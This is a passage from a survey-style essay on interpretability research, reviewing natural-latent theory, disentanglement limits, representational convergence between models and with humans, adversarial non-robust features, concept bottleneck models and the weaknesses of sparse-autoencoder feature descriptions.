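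Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell use a coin example to show how the errors add up. Carol starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely for a coin. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

1. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. For someone who knows it, the first batch of flips gives no help in predicting the second.
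2. The majority result satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the two batches can disagree when the coin is nearly fair.
3. The size of this error is the doubt that remains about the first batch's majority after seeing only the second batch. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip.
4. A thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03. Serious doubt therefore remains only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 0.06. The doubt is then about 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.
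5. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058, which is about 0.12 bits.

Someone who thinks in terms of the bias can therefore predict Carol's majority result with very little doubt, but someone who knows only that heads won can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. The majority result is not a natural latent because it fails mediation. Even among coins that favour heads, a batch with 900 heads predicts another batch with about 900. The bias does better, but Carol can't learn it exactly from any finite number of flips. If she rounds it coarsely, she can recover it from either batch, but some of the connection between the batches goes unexplained. If she rounds it finely, she explains more of the connection but often recovers slightly different values from the two batches.

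The theorem improves on the general arguments about translation by stating exactly what two minds must share. But its assumptions are hard to satisfy. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Training does not ensure that any part of a network's activations satisfies mediation, and networks trained on planetary orbits have predicted them well without recovering Newton's law of gravitation. The theorem also guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function might be too long for anyone to find or use.

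Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to Quine's problem that different internal structures can fit the same evidence. Their theorem avoids part of that problem by ignoring some of the differences. For example, it treats "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" as the same latent because each determines the other. Ignoring such differences may be good enough for predicting what a machine will do.

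### Different factors behind the same data

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a less encouraging theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that no method can be sure of finding a "disentangled" representation from unlabelled data alone. In such a representation, changing one of the separate factors that produced the data, such as the shape, size or position of an object in a picture, changes one number. Many researchers had hoped that a network could discover these factors without labels.

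The directions a (praise) and b (formality) from the discussion of grue show why. Suppose this time that praise and formality vary independently across reviews and that both follow the same bell curve. Then their scaled sum and difference, s and d, are also independent and follow that same curve. The same reviews would appear with the same probabilities whether the basic factors were praise and formality or s and d, so collecting more reviews would not show which pair is basic.

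Rotating the axes this way works only for bell curves, but the theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution. There are infinitely many ways to remix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one and the data stay the same. The proof assumes that the true factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without this assumption. They also stress that recovering the true factors may still be possible in practice. The learner has to assume something about the form of the answer, and the data have to fit that assumption. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that a few items are enough to describe each activation. If this is wrong for some part of a model, the items they find there may not be the ones the model uses.

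Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple pictures whose factors they knew. They used six training methods, each at six strengths and from 50 random starting points, and scored how well the networks separated the known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to tell a good network from a bad one without labels. When they chose settings using one scoring method and one set of pictures and applied them to others, those settings matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time. These were small networks and toy-like pictures, so the percentages may not apply to large language models, but the results show that the same training on the same data can lead to different factors.

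The two theorems are compatible. Anyone who knows a and b can calculate s and d, and vice versa, so Wentworth and Lorell would count the two pairs as a single latent. Their theorem can guarantee that two learners have the same information, but not that they divide it along the same directions. Interpretability researchers usually need the directions too, because a unit is often a single direction. A person and a model could share every natural latent while none of the model's units matched a human concept.

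### How far models agree with one another

Neither theorem shows how much real networks have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training task or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that gave rise to them are the real things.

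Two networks have different neurons, and often different numbers of them, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures whose activations in a vision model were closest to its own. They made the same kind of list for each caption, using a language model. The score is the average fraction of entries that a picture's list shares with its caption's list. With 1,024 pairs and lists of ten, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and two models with identical lists would score 1.

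Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, so their lists shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. That is about sixteen times the level expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that part of the gap arises because captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

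"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also proves that certain learners converge exactly in an idealized world where every observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. Real observations lose some of that information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and a photograph can't show that someone believes in free speech.

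*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, and it rises for wide networks even when their activations are unrelated. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations were no more alike.

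To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They then repeated the entire comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

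or zero if the observed score is below τ. If the observed score were 0.50 and τ were 0.40, for instance, the calibrated score would be 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and language model capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between capability and the overlap of neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models agreed more about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the criteria of agreement and find the same mismatch. The Platonic claim concerns agreement at the top of the ranking, but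 the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

Two models can share neighbours without sharing concepts. One could group a set of beach photographs together because of the sand, and the other could group the same photographs because of the flat horizon. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry, that spurious correlations may pass for genuine representation under the Platonic hypothesis unless it includes a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does in a task, much as Freiesleben's test requires.

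### How far models agree with people

Psychologists can compare people's similarity judgments with a network's by showing three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a teapot, and asking which is the odd one out. Guessing gives the expected answer a third of the time. People sometimes disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a limit of 67.67% for a widely used set of object pictures, and finds that representations from language models predict people's choices, but with accuracy below this limit.

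Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind such choices. They used 4.7 million human judgments about 1,854 objects and simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. In the simulation, the two pictures with the most similar activations counted as the pair that belongs together. From each set of choices they derived a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. The overall patterns of similarity correlated at 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. The best-matched individual dimensions reached a correlation of 0.80.

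Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, such as food or animals, while more of the network's concerned how things look, such as round or green, or mixed the two. Even the dimensions that seemed to match differed on closer inspection. For example, one of the network's dimensions seemed to be about animals, but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh.

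This is a problem for the human-concept standard because the network's dimensions had passed the usual tests. Volunteers could label many of them, and pictures generated to maximize a dimension's value fitted its label. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures on which people and the network disagreed. They also found many cases where people and the network made the same choice for different reasons.

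Language models may be closer to people in this respect. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also took images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models' choices yielded 66 stable dimensions, many easy to interpret, that aligned strongly with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) adds that models that also take images matched human choices better. These models are old, but the result shows that human-like groupings can emerge even when no one trains a model to reproduce people's similarity judgments. It is weaker evidence that all learners would find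 these groupings, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

How closely learners' concepts match also depends on the kind of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on about 4,400 words. The models resembled people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. A learner's body and senses may therefore affect which concepts it acquires, even when it has read a great deal about the ones it lacks.

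Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested whether agreement between models and people depends on how broad the categories are. They collected new odd-one-out judgments between very different things, within a single category, and across a category boundary. They compared vision models' choices with people's majority answer, before and after tuning the models on human-like judgments. To produce enough of these human-like judgments, they fitted one model to existing human choices and used it to label a much larger set of pictures.

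| Kind of comparison | Models before tuning | Agreement among people | Models after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% | Up to 93% |

Before tuning, the models were good at identifying where a category ends, which is close to what many of them had been trained to do. They were much worse at the broad arrangement of categories, and the weakest scored little better than chance. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Consistent with this, Gröger and colleagues found that different networks' representations are more alike in their near neighbours than in their overall layout, although the two studies used different measures. After tuning, some models matched the majority better than people matched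 one another, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, whereas its training data and training task mattered much more. In the 2025 study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision models, but well below the tuned ones.

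Tuning also improved the models' performance in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to classify pictures after seeing one example of each class. This may be because human categories capture real structure that the networks had missed. But people also chose the categories in those tests, which gave models tuned towards human categories an advantage. A task that doesn't depend on human labels, such as predicting how an object will move, would be a fairer test of whether human categories are better for a machine.

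Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, offer an explanation for the partial match. They used categories from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each member was. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped language models' representations of the same words and found that the groups resembled the human categories, but the models captured typicality poorly. They then scored the groupings with a measure from information theory that penalizes both complicated groupings and groups whose members differ a lot. By this measure, the models' groupings were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favor compression, while people keep extra detail that helps them adapt to different situations. If so, human and model concepts could differ permanently without either being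 mistaken, because people and models would be solving different problems.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Disagreement with people would matter less if the features that only networks use were useless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether they are useless by studying adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a photograph of a dog can look unchanged to a person while a classifier labels it a cat. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the classifier was responding to patterns that do help to identify cats but that people don't notice, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as malfunctions.

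Their main experiment had four steps.

1. Take a picture of a dog and change it very slightly, until a trained classifier labels it a cat.
2. Give the changed picture the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. Do the same for a whole training set, so that the labels look wrong to people throughout.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

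The new classifier classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, even though every picture labelled "cat" in its training data looked like a dog or something else. It should have failed if the small changes had been meaningless, so whatever it learned from them was also present in real pictures of cats and helped to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns "non-robust features", because they predict the right label but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

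This is some of the best evidence for model-native concepts, because networks rely on these useful features and people have no ready counterpart for them. A researcher using only human concepts would have to conclude that this classifier had been trained on nonsense. But the experiment doesn't show how many separate features are involved, or whether any of them is a reusable grouping rather than one of many faint statistical cues.

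The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) replied in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* that a feature can be predictive and still be an artefact, a product of the way a system processes its input. Lens flare, for example, is a bright streak across a photograph caused by light scattering inside the lens. Nothing in the scene has that shape, so it would be a mistake to take the streak for an object, but it is a reliable sign that a strong light was shining towards the camera. Someone who understood lenses could use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner argues that we need a similar understanding of networks before we can decide whether to study their strange features, use them or discard them.

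His reply limits what the experiment shows about the world without refuting the result, since an artefact that works on new pictures still carries information about them. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so a feature could succeed by tracking how people collected or processed them. Testing the same features on pictures from new cameras and new places would help show whether this happened. If a feature kept working, there would be better reason to call it a discovery about cats. Whether a feature is an artefact matters less for interpretability, because an accurate account of a network has to include any artefact the network uses to decide what is in a picture.

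### Why shared concepts may not be human ones

Adversarial examples also show how models could agree with one another but not with people. A picture altered to fool one network often fools other networks that the attacker had no access to. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. If they are right, models share some features that people can't see. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that whether several models share a distinction is a separate question from whether people can describe it.

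Models may also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. They often learn from the same photographs and text, so they may pick up the same quirks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may prefer systems that reason and perform like people, and therefore build models that converge on human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their hypothesis covers only systems trained for many tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that only drives a car.

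In vision models, however, shared features tend to be the ones people recognize. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) used 22,248 pictures of objects to describe each of 162 models by 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Volunteers who judged a sample of 1,059 dimensions found no clear visual or conceptual theme in 78% of those most specific to one model, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in the part of a macaque's brain that recognizes objects. This is evidence for a limited form of natural abstraction, at least among models trained mostly on pictures that people took.

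Two further results count against a stronger reading. First, neither a model's size nor its accuracy on a standard test predicted how many of its dimensions were shared, so there was no sign that better models have fewer idiosyncratic dimensions. Second, widely shared dimensions were hardly more important than the others. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity judgments, the loss had almost no correlation (0.08) with how widely other models shared that dimension. Some of the dimensions without a clear theme may be by-products of the extraction method, but a researcher who kept only the recognizable ones would discard dimensions that, on average, matter about as much in determining which pictures the model treats as alike.

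## Scoring units against human descriptions

Mahner and colleagues measured what a dimension did even when volunteers found no clear theme in it. Most methods for scoring units instead compare each unit with a list of labels or a description someone has written, and give a low score to any unit that doesn't match. Researchers have changed these methods considerably since 2017, but they all still require someone to decide what counts as a match.

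### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison in *Network Dissection*. In the image classifiers they studied, each unit produces a small map of its activity across the picture. They compared a unit's active region with regions people had outlined and named.

1. Run the network on every picture in a labelled collection, and find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
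2. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above that level. Call the marked region M.
3. For each concept, such as "dog", take the region L that has this label.
4. Divide the overlap of M and L by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over all the pictures:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The concept with the highest IoU (intersection over union) becomes the unit's label if its IoU is above 0.04. Suppose the unit's active pixels, M, number 1,000, the concept's pixels, L, number 9,400, and 400 pixels are in both. Together M and L cover 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.04, although 60% of the unit's active pixels lie outside the concept. The cutoff has to be low because a unit that counts as active at one location in 200 cannot cover a large or common object. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking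 of the networks.

The labels came from Broden, a collection of 63,305 pictures and 1,197 concepts that Bau and colleagues assembled from existing datasets, merging labels with shared synonyms. A program supplied the colour names. A single expert labelled ADE20K, one of the largest sources, because Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2017) wanted consistent names. Using one annotator keeps disagreement between people out of the data but does not resolve it. *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* reports that even this annotator, relabelling 61 pictures six months later, gave the same label to only 82.4% of the pixels.

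Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are a better choice of unit than mixtures of neurons. They rotated the activations, much as s and d replaced a and b in the discussion of grue. The rotation preserved all the information, but far fewer of the new directions matched a labelled concept. This is good evidence that single neurons in these networks are closer to human concepts than arbitrary directions are. We can conclude little from it about the neurons that matched no label, since Broden may have lacked their concepts.

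### Whether a concept raises the score

A unit can match a label without affecting the network's answer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) therefore measured a concept's effect on that answer, using a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

To find out whether stripes help a classifier recognize zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a probe to tell their activations apart. The probe supplies a direction, v, that points towards the striped examples. For each picture x of a zebra, the researcher calculates

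S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the activation, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h measures how fast that score changes in each direction. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so 170 out of 200 would give 0.85.

The score counts only signs, so it would be 0.85 whether stripes mattered a great deal or hardly at all for those 170 pictures. A meaningless direction can also get a high score by chance, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues retrain the probe with many different sets of random pictures and check that the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

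The person running the test chooses the pictures of the concept. Retraining varies only the random pictures, so it doesn't address disagreement between users about which pictures count as "striped". The probe will also use any other difference that helps separate the concept pictures from the random ones. If most of the striped examples are animals on grassland, v may point partly towards grass.

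Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic eye disease. The model often rated mild cases as moderate, and a lesion typical of more advanced disease had a high TCAV score for the mild grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that lesion less weight. Her concepts were the right standard for judging the diagnosis, and they helped to locate an error. But the test could cover only signs of disease that doctors had already named, so it could not show whether the model used others.

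### Concepts as a compulsory step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the concepts into the network itself in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A bottleneck model works in two stages:

input x → concepts c → answer y

The first stage might estimate from a photograph whether a bird has features such as black wings or a hooked bill. The second stage names the species using only those estimates. Engineers who build a model this way are acting on the normative claim that units should match human concepts.

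Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a justification for this design. They call a model interpretable to a user if translating its answer into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and having the user work out the answer. Nobody could check this for every input, since even 100 black-or-white pixels allow 2^100 pictures, or about 10^30. But if the answer depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are only 1,024 cases to check. The definition is relative to the user, so a model can be interpretable to an ornithologist but not to a beginner.

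Crowd workers had labelled the birds' attributes, and their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", they recorded black wings for every crow. They then kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species. The vote removes careless errors but also real variation. A male and a female of the same species get identical labels even if their plumage differs, and a bird whose wings are hidden is still labelled with a wing colour.

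The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. With the bottleneck model, though, a person could correct a mistaken concept and see the answer change.

That benefit depends on the concept estimates meaning what their names suggest. The estimates are usually probabilities, which can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, an effect known as concept leakage. Suppose the first stage gives "black wings" a probability of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both amount to "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

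Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used the two estimates to tell odd digits from even ones in pictures that showed neither a 4 nor a 5. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the concepts should have been useless, yet the predictions were much better than guessing. A person who knew only that both answers were "no" could not have made those predictions, so the model would fail Barbiero and colleagues' test. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 removes the extra information, though it usually makes the predictions less accurate.

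### A different dataset gives a different explanation

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how far such explanations depend on the labelled pictures. They explained the same trained model twice, first with labels from ADE20K and then from another dataset, Pascal. The explanations were often very different, and since the model had not changed, the labels must have caused the difference.

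Some of this dependence on the dataset is harmless. A dataset with no label for snow cannot produce an explanation that mentions snow, and two explanations can both be true but incomplete. The dependence becomes a problem when a researcher treats the explanation as an account of the model, because the finding then partly reflects the choice of dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the categories they were meant to explain. If a network can recognize a bedroom more easily than a lamp, it probably does not recognize bedrooms by their lamps. Some methods use hundreds of concepts, but the people in their study could work with 32 at most. A longer list might fit the model better, but fewer people could use it.

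### Missing concepts that disturb the known ones

A bottleneck model can perform badly because its list of concepts is incomplete, and more labels of the same sort may not help. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect one kind of missing concept. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks, but a traveller who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both poles at once. Without the concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

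To look for such contradictions, Parisini and colleagues take the directions q₁ and q₂ that a bottleneck model has learned for two known concepts, and a direction d from a sparse autoencoder. They calculate how similar each pair of directions is, on a scale from −1 to 1. The three directions are "frustrated" if

sign(q₁, q₂) ≠ sign(q₁, d) × sign(q₂, d)

In the example from news headlines, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, so the left side is negative. Emotional intensity tends to accompany both, so the right side is positive and the three concepts are frustrated. The amount of frustration for a pair of known concepts is the largest size of the product on the right among the dictionary directions that frustrate the pair.

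The similarity is not the ordinary angle between two directions. Parisini and colleagues train a separate classifier, without a bottleneck, to do the same task. They then weight each direction by how much it changes that classifier's answer, using the matrix

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where p is the classifier's probability for "yes" and g is its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, and they average only over cases near the borderline. Two directions therefore count as similar if they push doubtful cases the same way.

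They also prove how missing concepts affect accuracy in an idealized setting, where all the concepts follow bell curves and combine by simple addition. The best accuracy anyone can reach with the known concepts alone is

1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

- T₁ is the useful signal in the known concepts.
- T₂ measures whether the missing concepts, as far as the known ones reflect them, push the answer the same way (positive) or the opposite way (negative).
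- T₃ is the part of the missing signal that the known concepts allow someone to recover.
- T₄ is the part that they do not, and σ² is random noise in the answers.

The invented numbers below keep T₄ + σ² at 4.

| Missing concepts | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the known ones | 4 | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Have no connection with them | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Conflict with them | 4 | −3 | 1 | 70% |

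The known concepts are equally informative in all three rows. The bottom row is worst because evidence from a known concept partly cancels the influence of something not on the list.

Consistent with the theory, simulations on 600 artificial datasets showed that frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relations between their concepts. The classifier without a bottleneck did about as well whether the missing concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them, so the task itself had not become harder.

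Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. In each task, they left out one of three concepts, measured the frustration between the other two, then restored the third and measured again. Frustration fell in both tasks, while the ordinary angle between directions showed no difference. This evidence is thin because the p-value for each task was 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and came from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also knew which concept was missing because they had removed it, and another language model had supplied the labels for the headlines.

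The method could still be useful because it treats a mismatch as a possible fault in the human list rather than in the unit. But it would not find a missing concept unrelated to the known ones, as in the middle row of the table, even if that concept were important.

### Grading features that nobody labelled

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid all this, because they train without labels. Researchers developed them to deal with superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. With x for the activation, dⱼ for the direction of each dictionary item and zⱼ for its strength, training minimizes

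‖x − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every strength above zero, so most dictionary items stay inactive on most inputs. Neither term involves human concepts.

Human concepts come in afterwards. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of items, so a language model usually reads the passages on which an item is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of coffee". A second model then uses the description to make predictions, and its success is the item's score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, set out three versions of the test:

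- **Simulation:** predict how active the item will be on each word. The score is the correlation with its real activity.
- **Detection:** pick out the passages in which the item is active.
- **Fuzzing:** look at passages with some words marked, and decide whether the marked words are the ones that activate the item.

This scoring uses no human annotators, so there is no annotator disagreement. The score measures whether one language model can use another's description, which is a reasonable substitute for human understanding only if the two models group things as people do. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, describe a whole activation in text rather than each of its parts separately.

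A description can also score well while giving a wrong idea of what the model represents. One reason is feature splitting, in which a single item in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded mainly to the letters and another mainly to the digits. All of these descriptions may be accurate, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary.

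Feature absorption is worse because it leaves hidden exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a feature for "starts with S" could be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a feature for the word "short" encoded its first letter instead.

This follows from the training formula. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. Using two items, each with strength 1, adds a penalty of 2λ. A single item that points along the sum needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the single item. A grader who looks only at words that activate the initial-S item won't find a problem with the description "starts with S", because the exceptions are among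 the words that don't activate it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a right dictionary size. If SAEs found a model's basic units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and none should break down further. The researchers moved items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions in a large dictionary, and many of that dictionary's items broke down further. An item for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

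People also have concepts of both Einstein and scientists, so this does not make either description wrong. But it undermines any claim about what share of a model's concepts are human, because researchers have to choose a dictionary size before they can count the concepts.

### Good scores from random parts

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because a test of thousands of places will find some that seem to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

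Heap and colleagues looked for this in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained SAEs on the resulting models and graded 100 items from each dictionary by fuzzing. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. As a control, they fed the model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance.

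The control suggests that an SAE can find an item for "coffee" even when the network has learned nothing about coffee, because a random network still responds the same way each time the word appears. The item's description is then true of the text but gives no information about training. Consistent with this, items from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer, while items from trained networks responded to a wider range of words at later layers. The usual score does not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues mention more encouraging results from earlier comparisons, in which the scores did separate trained from random networks with only one layer, and SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

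Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the directions dⱼ at random values, another let them move only a little from a random start, and a third fixed the patterns that determine when each item is active. They tested these dictionaries on the small language model Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
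|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding labelled properties with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fraction of variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. Training still shaped part of each partly random SAE. When the directions were fixed, for example, training could still adjust when each item was active, which is what a description depends on. But researchers often treat the direction as the concept's place in the model, and these scores would hardly show that the direction was random.

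Real models come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in practice, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while another explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. If real activations resemble these artificial ones, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary, even one that reconstructs activations well.

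### Descriptions of causes and effects

Even a correct description of what activates a unit may not explain what the unit does. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from image classifiers. Units that responded selectively to one category, such as cats, were no more important to the network's accuracy than units whose activity made no obvious sense. This shows that a clear description of a unit does not indicate how much the unit matters. It does not prove that a selective unit does nothing, since the network may have backups for it.

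Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found something similar in language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, they scored each SAE feature on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored high on both. When they discarded features with weak effects, steering worked two to three times as well.

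Researchers at Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, and the model's advice on reaching a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers use such demonstrations to confirm descriptions they wrote without looking at the features' effects. When Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's results on another model, they also had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. Anyone who relies on feature names, for example to build a detector for harmful intent from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, would have to deal with both problems.

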